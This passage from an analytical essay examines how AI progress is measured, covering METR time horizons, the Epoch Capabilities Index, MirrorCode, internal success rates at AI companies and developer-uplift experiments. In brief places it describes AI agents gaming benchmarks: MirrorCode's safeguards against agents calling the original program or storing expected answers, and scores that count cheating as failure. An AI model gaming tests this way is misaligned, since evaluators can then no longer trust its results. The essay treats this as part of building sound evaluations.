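Near the top of the suite, the horizon depends heavily on β, the slope of the fitted curve. Suppose two agents both pass 77% of one-hour tasks, but one has a β of 0.6 and the other 0.8. The first has a horizon of 4 hours and a predicted failure rate of 0.9% on one-minute tasks. The second has a horizon of 2 hours 50 minutes and a predicted failure rate of 0.3%. A few careless failures on trivial tasks can therefore make the curve shallower and lengthen the horizon.

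In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the change could only improve its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

### Why longer tasks are hard to add

The simplest problem is the shortage of hard tasks. When a model passes most of the suite, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit, and the estimate depends on whether the few hard tasks happen to suit it. Most of the suite is private, and when Barry used only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Almost all of the drop came from excluding a few public tasks in machine-learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 seems to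 be good at this kind of work generally, so its scores may be legitimate. But a handful of tasks shouldn't have that much influence on a measure of AI progress.

Adding tasks costs money, and METR also has to find out how long each one takes people. Kwa counts a working month as 167 hours, so four attempts at a month-long task would need 668 hours of skilled work if everyone finished. METR relies on estimates rather than measured times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

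Those estimates are rough. Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. Even a single measured attempt was within a factor of three of the true time in only about 80% of cases, partly because people differ in speed. Errors this large can bias the longest estimates upward. If many tasks take eight hours and the estimates vary widely, most estimates of 30 hours will be too high. Barry therefore suspects that METR has overstated the horizons of the strongest models.

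The third obstacle is automatic grading, which requires each task to have a clear goal that a program can check. As the storage example showed, this requirement rules out much of what makes long projects difficult. METR could not solve this problem by paying for more tasks and more human attempts, because a program would still have to be able to grade the new tasks.

Tasks that can be graded automatically are also easier to train on, so models get far more practice at them than at other work. Kwa says that to avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. Models' code passes tests more often than it satisfies maintainers, which is some evidence that automatically graded tasks do overstate real-world performance.

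The shortage of hard tasks mainly makes the time horizon imprecise, while the estimated times can bias it in one direction. The limits of automatic grading affect what the horizon means, even if METR measures it perfectly.

### How much the analysis matters

Barry also tests whether other reasonable choices would have changed the horizons. The table shows several results for Opus 4.6, whose estimate was the most sensitive to those choices.

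| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

To correct for errors in human times, Barry added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This approach is sensible but shaky, since nobody can observe the error-free case. For the standard method, Barry could not rule out any true reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

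Barry also tried other curve shapes, which changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Giving every model the same β produced the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. METR's standard method estimates β separately for each model, which seems to add more noise than information. Most alternatives lowered the horizons of recent models but kept them within the published intervals. Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

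Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to METR's data. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models.

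A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, and most of its advantage came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curve and the line nearly overlap for the strongest models, so this correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

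Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able the AIs were on these tasks, but less reliable on how long a task, in human time, they could complete.

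The relation between task length and difficulty could also change again for longer tasks. Going from 100 to 200 hours may add more or less difficulty than going from 1 to 2 hours. If there is another range beyond 30 hours where difficulty barely rises with length, future horizons would increase sharply without much improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, progress would appear to stall.

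### Why the pace is steadier than the horizons

The doubling time has changed less under these reanalyses than the horizons have. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

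The arithmetic explains why. If every human time is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale,

log₂(c × horizon) = log₂(c) + log₂(horizon),

so all the points move up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Suppose the true horizon grew from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, which is three doublings. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, METR would measure growth from 2 hours to 16, which is still three doublings.

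An error that affects only the long tasks changes the measured doubling time. If the times for short tasks are right and those for long tasks are twice what they should be, METR would measure growth from 1 hour to 8 as growth from 1 hour to 16. That is four doublings instead of three, so the doubling time would seem to be three months instead of four. This is a real possibility because most of the long tasks have no measured times. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in the long estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related concern that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be checked with the public data.

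Errors in human times matter more when measuring progress over short periods. Between the first GPT-4 in 2023 and Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the measured horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, or about 7.5 doublings. Barry's correction for these errors would remove about 0.65 of a doubling, less than a tenth of the total. But Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 1.3 doublings longer. If the correction applied only to the newer model, it would remove half of that gain. The evidence for rapid progress over several years is therefore much better than the evidence that progress sped up in any particular few months.

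Accurate measurements of past progress can still support different forecasts. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of the trend to the data from version 1.1. The models fit about equally well but made very different predictions.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids the need to time people. It covered 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles METR's:

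expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three from published scores and its own tests. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and both have a slope of 0.1. The formula puts the model 22 points above the old benchmark and 14 points below the new one, so the new benchmark is 36 points harder. Epoch AI can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with a model tested only on the new one. A trend based on the index can continue after its older benchmarks saturate, as long as some models have been tested on both the old and the new ones.

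The slope matters because the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and small on another. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Somebody who followed only ARC-AGI would see the score nearly triple, while somebody who followed only WeirdML would see steady, modest progress.

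A score on the index means nothing by itself because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen other anchor points. Epoch AI also fits all the data together, so new results can slightly change the scores of old models. Some of the data are scores that developers report for their own models, and developers can train models for popular benchmarks.

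Epoch AI nevertheless describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The same progress therefore appears as a fairly straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's, unless METR's chart uses a logarithmic axis. At most one of these shapes can be correct, and there may be no correct shape.

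### Does any scale have equal units?

To say that AI progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, we need a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. Lewis thinks that we can usually tell from existing measures which of two models is better, but not by how much.

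Lewis considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. The horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is only 1.3 doublings, which seems more reasonable, but progress on that scale is roughly linear rather than exponential.

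People may also need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. Someone who knows little mathematics could spend weeks on a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour, but we wouldn't normally call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If the time people need grows this way, exponential growth in the horizon could reflect steady growth in ability. Lewis also notes that the share of METR's tasks that a model passes rises by about 6 percentage points each time its horizon doubles.

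The ECI's units depend on the assumed shape of the curve that connects capability to scores. Lewis points out that this shape is mostly a convention. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868).

Benchmarks also change as models improve, because designers choose tasks that separate the models available at the time. The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from about 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of it. Lewis suggests that both measures may have shifted at that time towards reasoning-heavy tasks, which separate newer models more sharply. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and METR's suite has a similar break between its very short tasks and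 its longer ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

Claims about the pace of AI progress now depend on such scales. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If a point at the top of that index represents about half as much improvement as a point lower down, capability did not accelerate. METR said the cause of the increase was uncertain, but Lewis's objection raises doubt about whether capability accelerated at all.

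I would not go as far as Lewis's "counsel of despair", but the objection is mostly right.

Some claims don't require the horizon scale to have equal units. On METR's tasks, the measured horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023, whatever that implies about capability in general. Forecasters can also use the scale if its trend has been straight for long enough, though Moss's result shows that the past data only weakly favour any one forecast. The evidence doesn't support the claim that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

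### Are equal gains in partial credit equal?

The same problem affects the partial-credit scores of long coding tasks. If one agent improves from 0.4 to 0.5 and another from 0.8 to 0.9, the straight line counts their gains equally. The S-shaped curve counts the second gain twice as much, because it raises the logit by 0.81, compared with 0.41 for the first. Ho and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

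Neither curve reflects what the marks are for. In the invoicing program, going from 0.4 to 0.5 might require adding a page that displays customers, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 might require converting years of existing records without losing any. On another task, the hard part might come first and the last few marks be for documentation. An average over many tasks mixes these cases, so a steady rise in average partial credit doesn't show that progress was steady.

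### What intermediate grades could add to a trend

Intermediate grades could still help with the shortage of informative results on long tasks. Evaluators can't estimate a horizon from tasks that every current agent fails, but they might see agents reach more milestones on those tasks a year or more before the first complete success.

To put that improvement on METR's scale, evaluators would first have to know how long people take to reach each milestone. Suppose two tasks each take a person 40 hours and have five equally weighted milestones.

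| Milestone | Human time to reach it, task A | Human time to reach it, task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 | 30 hours | 32 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours | 40 hours |

An agent that reaches the first three milestones scores 0.6 on either task. That work takes a person 10 hours on task A and 24 hours on task B. Multiplying the score by the task's length would give 24 hours for both.

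With these times, evaluators could treat each milestone as a test item with its own human time. Nguyen and Fithian describe a general method that would work here. Evaluators estimate each item's difficulty and each agent's ability, find how difficulty depends on human time, and then calculate the human time at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. They should also check that human time predicts which milestones agents reach, and that the relation is similar for short and long times. The relation may not hold. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no correlation with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

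If people are timed on each milestone instead of the whole task, someone who gives up after the third milestone still provides three usable times, whereas METR's current method discards the whole attempt. This could save a lot of expensive data on tasks that take weeks, which many people may not finish.

Milestones within one task are not independent tests. To account for similarity between tasks, METR already divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. By that rule, five milestones would together count as about 2.2 tasks, so 31 long tasks with five milestones each would count as 69 tasks rather than 155.

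Telling the agent about the milestones could also change what the task measures. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because each problem can be solved independently. If the instructions divide a 40-hour project into 20 clearly specified pieces, the agent no longer has to plan the project, which may be the hardest part. Evaluators can avoid this by hiding the milestones from the agent and using them only for grading.

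A horizon based on milestones would also need its own historical data. An agent that often gets partway through long tasks would usually have a longer horizon under milestone grading than under pass-or-fail grading, so adding the new figures to the old chart would create a jump unrelated to better models. Evaluators would have to grade older models the same way, which gets harder with time. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

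## Can measurement reach week-long projects and work without a clear test?

METR's suite had too few long tasks, partly because each task needs a result that a program can check. Projects that rebuild existing software are both very long and easy to check, because evaluators can run the original and the copy on the same input and compare what they print.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

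Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, has 25 projects of this kind. The original programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The agent can't see the source code or use the internet. It gets the documentation, some example test inputs, and a copy of the program that it can run any number of times. The agent has to work out a structure for the whole program itself, whereas Shetty and colleagues' pipeline had Zopfli's source code and could translate it function by function.

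Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about 34% of them. A project counts as solved only if, on every test, the agent's version prints exactly what the original prints, including error messages.

The obvious way to cheat is to write a program that just calls the original and returns its answers. To prevent this, Epoch AI scores the agent's code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. The held-out tests catch agents that only store the expected answers. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat to get a high score, none succeeded against the current setup.

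Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

The agent's best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, which seems fair, but under the benchmark's rule they count as failures and get no credit.

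That rule is harsher on programs with more tests. If an agent passed each test 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass all the tests 82% of the time for a program with 200 tests, but only 14% of the time for one with 2,001. The difference is probably smaller in practice because real errors cluster, since one bug often breaks many tests.

### Budgets for month-long work

Epoch AI points out that many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. An agent may then fail because it ran out of money. One run on one of the largest MirrorCode projects cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

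The public leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Agents write each one in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada, which makes 30 tasks. Agents get three attempts at each task, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. No model has fully solved the benchmark.

Testing one model takes 90 attempts, which would cost about $23,000 if each cost as much as the gotree run, or $234,000 if each cost as much as the 19-day run. The seven-day limit also means that a slow model can rank below a fast one of equal ability on the leaderboard, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. The limit would have stopped the 19-day run little more than a third of the way through.

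The human times are much less certain than the costs. The top of the range for gotree is 8.5 times the bottom, a gap of about three doublings, which take a little over a year at the pace METR measured after 2023. So the gotree result is good evidence that an agent can do a project that takes a person weeks, but the time estimate is too uncertain to place that agent on METR's chart to within a year of progress.

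Agents may also be relying on memory, since the originals are open-source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them. This suggests that memory doesn't explain most of the successes, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. The comparison would be stronger if the two groups of programs were equally difficult, but the programs that models remember best may be the famous ones, which may also be larger.

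### An answer for every input

An existing program provides a right answer for every input, which most work lacks. This helps the agent even more than it helps the evaluators, who can make a new test by running the original program on a new input and recording the output.

In the SpecBench study by Zhao and colleagues, one agent wrote a database that could join tables and group rows, but couldn't do both in the same query. The visible tests never combined the two. A MirrorCode agent could have found this fault without the held-out tests by creating similar tests itself, such as running the combined query on both the original program and its own version.

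Suppose a company asks for a new feature in its invoicing program, and the agent has to decide what happens when a customer pays the same bill twice. The program could return the money, hold it as credit or ask somebody. The agent can't look up the answer in an existing program, and the person who wrote the request may not have thought about it. A good engineer would notice the gap and ask. That skill doesn't help on MirrorCode, where the original program's behavior already determines the answer to every such question. If the original has a bug that affects a test, the agent has to copy the bug.

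MirrorCode projects are also unusually easy to grade partway through. A tool lets the agent run the visible tests at any time without ending the attempt, and a program with 40 commands has 40 fairly natural milestones. Evaluators could record how many commands work after each day. The count would stay at zero until the agent's program could read its input, and it wouldn't show whether another person could maintain the code.

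### METR's longer suite

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses both long tasks and tasks without a clear test. It presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite, TH2, has more open-ended tasks. It also has tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old suite, which could not support measurements above 16 hours.

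In the update, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. With the older suite, METR had estimated 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The new figure lies between them, so it is better evidence that rapid growth has continued than that growth has sped up.

At this pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. If METR adds tasks ten times longer than the best model can handle, models will pass half of them about a year later. A suite that can measure horizons up to 40 hours would need 400-hour tasks to last one more year. Each person METR times on such a task would have to work on it full-time for ten weeks.

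Few people will finish tasks that take weeks, so suites of long tasks have to rely on estimates of how long people would take. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals on METR's horizons by only 14%. But that figure doesn't account for a bias shared across the estimates for month-long projects, which would also distort the trend.

### Tasks that need judgement

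The update also includes work that no program can grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

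These two results are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard, so that a design can be competent without being one METR would want to run. The verdict on usefulness would then work like a pass-or-fail grade, and the rating against the bar like partial credit. The ratings show a good deal of progress over the year, but counting only useful designs would show none.

The ratings have the usual weakness of partial credit, though, because nobody knows whether the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the distance from "borderline above" to useful. Finding no useful designs also doesn't show that a model can't produce them. If a model had produced 30 independent designs and none was useful, its true rate of useful designs could still be close to 10%, at 95% confidence.

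In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Measuring how well a model scores arguments requires a reference, and for philosophy the only one available is usually other people's judgement. Researchers can use that reference to show that a model is bad at the task, but not that it is better than the people who supplied the reference, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

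Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is almost unavoidable when experts do the grading. METR can run the same tests on models released years apart, but its researchers' idea of a useful evaluation will change as the field does. They could guard against this by mixing unlabelled old designs with the new ones and regrading them all.

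### Success on real research tasks

Another approach is to count how often agents succeed at the work people give them, instead of using a benchmark. The most direct figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

The average combines very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model for its users.

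Much of this work comes without hidden tests, so a person or a model has to judge whether the agent completed the task. If that judge wrongly accepted 10% of failures and rejected 10% of successes, measured success rates of 23% and 46% would correspond to true rates of 16% and 45%. The true rate would have nearly tripled, while the measured rate only doubled.

The mix of tasks can change too. Researchers who trust their agents more in October than in March may give them harder work, so the figures would understate the improvement. Or researchers may have learned which requests agents handle well and stopped making the others, so even an unchanged model would score higher in October.

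The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents is lower than METR's benchmark would predict, even though they had four more months of development than the model METR tested. In June, METR measured a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, counting cheating as failure. If the model's curve has the slope of 0.6 per doubling used in the earlier example, it should pass about 77% of tasks that take a person 2 hours 50 minutes, the midpoint of OpenAI's range on a logarithmic scale.

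On the same curve, 46% at that length implies a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes for real research tasks, about a fifth of the horizon METR measured in June. If the benchmark horizon doubled again by October, the real-work horizon would be about a tenth of the October benchmark figure.

### Are the charts wrong?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts and benchmark extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon Naam derives from benchmarks is 33 times the one for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times the one for Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September.

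Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. So by Naam's account, these companies' agents are 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

That is a striking result if both sides of the comparison measure the same thing, and there are several reasons to think they don't.

On the benchmark side, Naam converts scores on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons rather than measuring the horizons directly. The conversion uses a rough rate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, which dates from the index's launch. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a model that scores 160 on mathematics benchmarks and 155 overall. A model's particular strengths can therefore shift its score by 5 points, which would double or halve the converted horizon.

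The conversion also gets less reliable the further it is extrapolated. At 5 points per doubling, a model that scores 20 points above GPT-5 has a horizon 16 times as long as GPT-5's. If the true rate at the top of the scale is 7 points per doubling, the horizon is only about 7 times as long. If METR's usual relation between the 80% and 50% horizons holds, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but the longest task in METR's earlier suite took 30 hours.

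The choice of 80% also matters because benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, whereas an employer's request may depend on data that nobody kept or on an idea that doesn't work. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised. Such tasks can have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. The table shows this effect for the earlier example of an agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, when a share of the tasks at every length is impossible.

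| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 2 hours 39 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 20% | 2 hours 13 minutes | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to about a fifth of its original length, even though the agent is no worse. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed an 80% success rate. Nobody outside these companies knows the real share, so we can't use this calculation to correct Naam's ratios. But it does show that an 80% horizon on unfiltered work is quite different from one on a cleaned-up benchmark.

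The two human times also assume different people. METR times people who are new to the project, and says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. When someone at OpenAI says a job takes 12 minutes, they probably mean for a colleague who knows the code. If a newcomer would need three times as long, the real-work horizon becomes 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio falls from 33 to 11.

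Real-work horizons were still five to ten times shorter than METR's in the rough comparison above, which avoids both the ECI and the 80% level. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. It also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 33 is consistent with its view. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as the length of real jobs that agents can do. He is wrong to treat the difference as a refutation of the chart, though it does count against forecasters who read the chart that way.

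### Is real work improving more slowly?

For forecasts, how fast real-work horizons grow matters more than how far they trail benchmark horizons. If real-work horizons are always a tenth of benchmark horizons but double just as often, they reach any given length about a year later. If they double half as often, the gap will keep widening.

Naam argues that they are moving apart. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, would predict.

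OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest the opposite. They rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which raises the logit by 1.05 on METR's type of curve. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon doubled about 1.75 times, or once every four months. A slope of 0.8 gives one doubling every 5.3 months, and a slope of 0.4 gives one every 2.7 months. These are crude conversions from two numbers, but they are close to METR's own doubling time of 3.6 months.

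Both results could be right. Naam's comparison starts in June and the other starts in March, so much of the improvement may have come in the spring. Agents may also have improved more at tasks they used to fail than at short tasks they already completed fairly reliably, which would raise the success rate on long tasks without lengthening the 80% horizon much. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell. Monthly success rates for tasks of several lengths, with an estimate of how many tasks were impossible, would help a great deal.

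### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work, though they still expect capabilities to improve quickly. Such a gap would be unsurprising because models get far more practice at work that can be graded automatically.

Some of the evidence for faster progress fits this view. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. A fourth measure, on which models work without outside tools, showed no similar acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it and could easily have missed a change.

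Other evidence fits less well. OpenAI's agents did badly on inference code, even though a program can test whether the code runs and how fast. They did well at watching training runs, which requires noticing when something looks odd. The inference tasks may have been longer or more complex, but being easy to check evidently isn't enough to make a task easy for agents.

Whether the gap is growing also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose that success on checkable work rises from 40% to 80%, while success on open-ended work rises from 10% to 30%. The difference grows from 30 percentage points to 50, but the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7. METR's judgement tasks have no percentages, only a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar. These ratings show that models are still weak at designing evaluations but are improving. They are too coarse to show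 whether that skill is falling further behind the models' coding ability.

Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations in comments to MIT Technology Review, and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The two sides of the dispute more or less agree on that much.

### Can agents that often fail speed up research tenfold?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) interprets the evidence from inside AI companies very differently from Naam. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has been rising about twice as fast since October 2025. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI, though Anthropic had the reasons redacted. Cotra, who did not work on that report or see the unredacted version, asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce this result.

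The argument works backwards from progress to labour. AI capability depends on the computing power used for training and on better methods, which get more capability from the same computing power. If the pace of progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, better methods must account for the entire increase. If computing power had been contributing between half as much as methods and the same amount, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

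Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress 2 to 3 times faster would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

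The required speed-up depends heavily on the choice of a square root. At the middle value of 2.5, the square root (an exponent of 0.5) gives a required speed-up of 6.3. If labour matters somewhat more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7, the required speed-up is 3.7. If labour matters less, with an exponent of 0.3, it is 21. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic's index has equal units, which Lewis disputes.

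A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. Suppose a researcher's job consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents completed 46% of them without using any human time. The researcher would still have to do the other 54%, so the speed-up could be at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9 times. To work ten times as fast, the researcher would have to be relieved of 90% of the hours.

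Part of the answer may be that 46% counts only tasks completed without help. An agent that finishes after a two-minute correction counts as a failure, even though it saves its user hours. Pass-or-fail grading on benchmarks loses the same information about partial progress. Another objection Naam lists is that Anthropic's models may be better than OpenAI's at this work. The self-reports may also be too high. Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less detail than OpenAI, and according to Cotra, METR's investigators said the redactions covered most of the evidence they had found most informative. Until Anthropic publishes something like OpenAI's success rates, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

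### Timing people instead of grading steps

The dispute is partly about how much faster people work with AI, which researchers can measure by timing them. METR timed experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe problems with a second experiment, begun in August 2025. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understated the speed-up. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. When developers ran several agents at once, the researchers could no longer tell how much time the developers had spent on each task.

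METR's latest design avoids the refusals by giving every participant an AI model. In the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), all participants tried to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

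The script still runs after each improvement, so its running time shows how far a participant has got, whatever route they took, and nobody has to grade steps or define milestones. Random assignment prevents the better engineers from systematically choosing the better model. Because the task is fixed, the result can't change just because people start giving agents different work, as OpenAI's success rates can.

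The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster work is with either model than without AI, and it can't confirm or refute Cotra's tenfold estimate. It also applies to one task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

The measured speed-up can also depend on the target. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had taken four hours to cut the running time to 30 minutes and eight hours to cut it to 25 minutes, while the Fable 5 group had taken 3 hours and 4.4 hours. The speed-up would be 1.3 times for the 30-minute target and 1.8 times for the 25-minute target. If people using the stronger model reach a result that people using the weaker one never reach, the speed-up for that result has no finite value.

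Repeating the design with each new model could produce a trend. If Fable 5 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 and a later model is 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, the later model should be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6 on that task, as long as both comparisons use the same target. A speed-up is a ratio of hours, so interpreting it doesn't require assuming how much capability a point on an index represents.

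The pilot still depends on a result that a computer can measure. For open-ended work, evaluators could keep the random assignment and ask experts, who wouldn't know which model each person used, to compare the finished products. The experts would have to judge only one product per participant, instead of the hundreds of steps that led to it.
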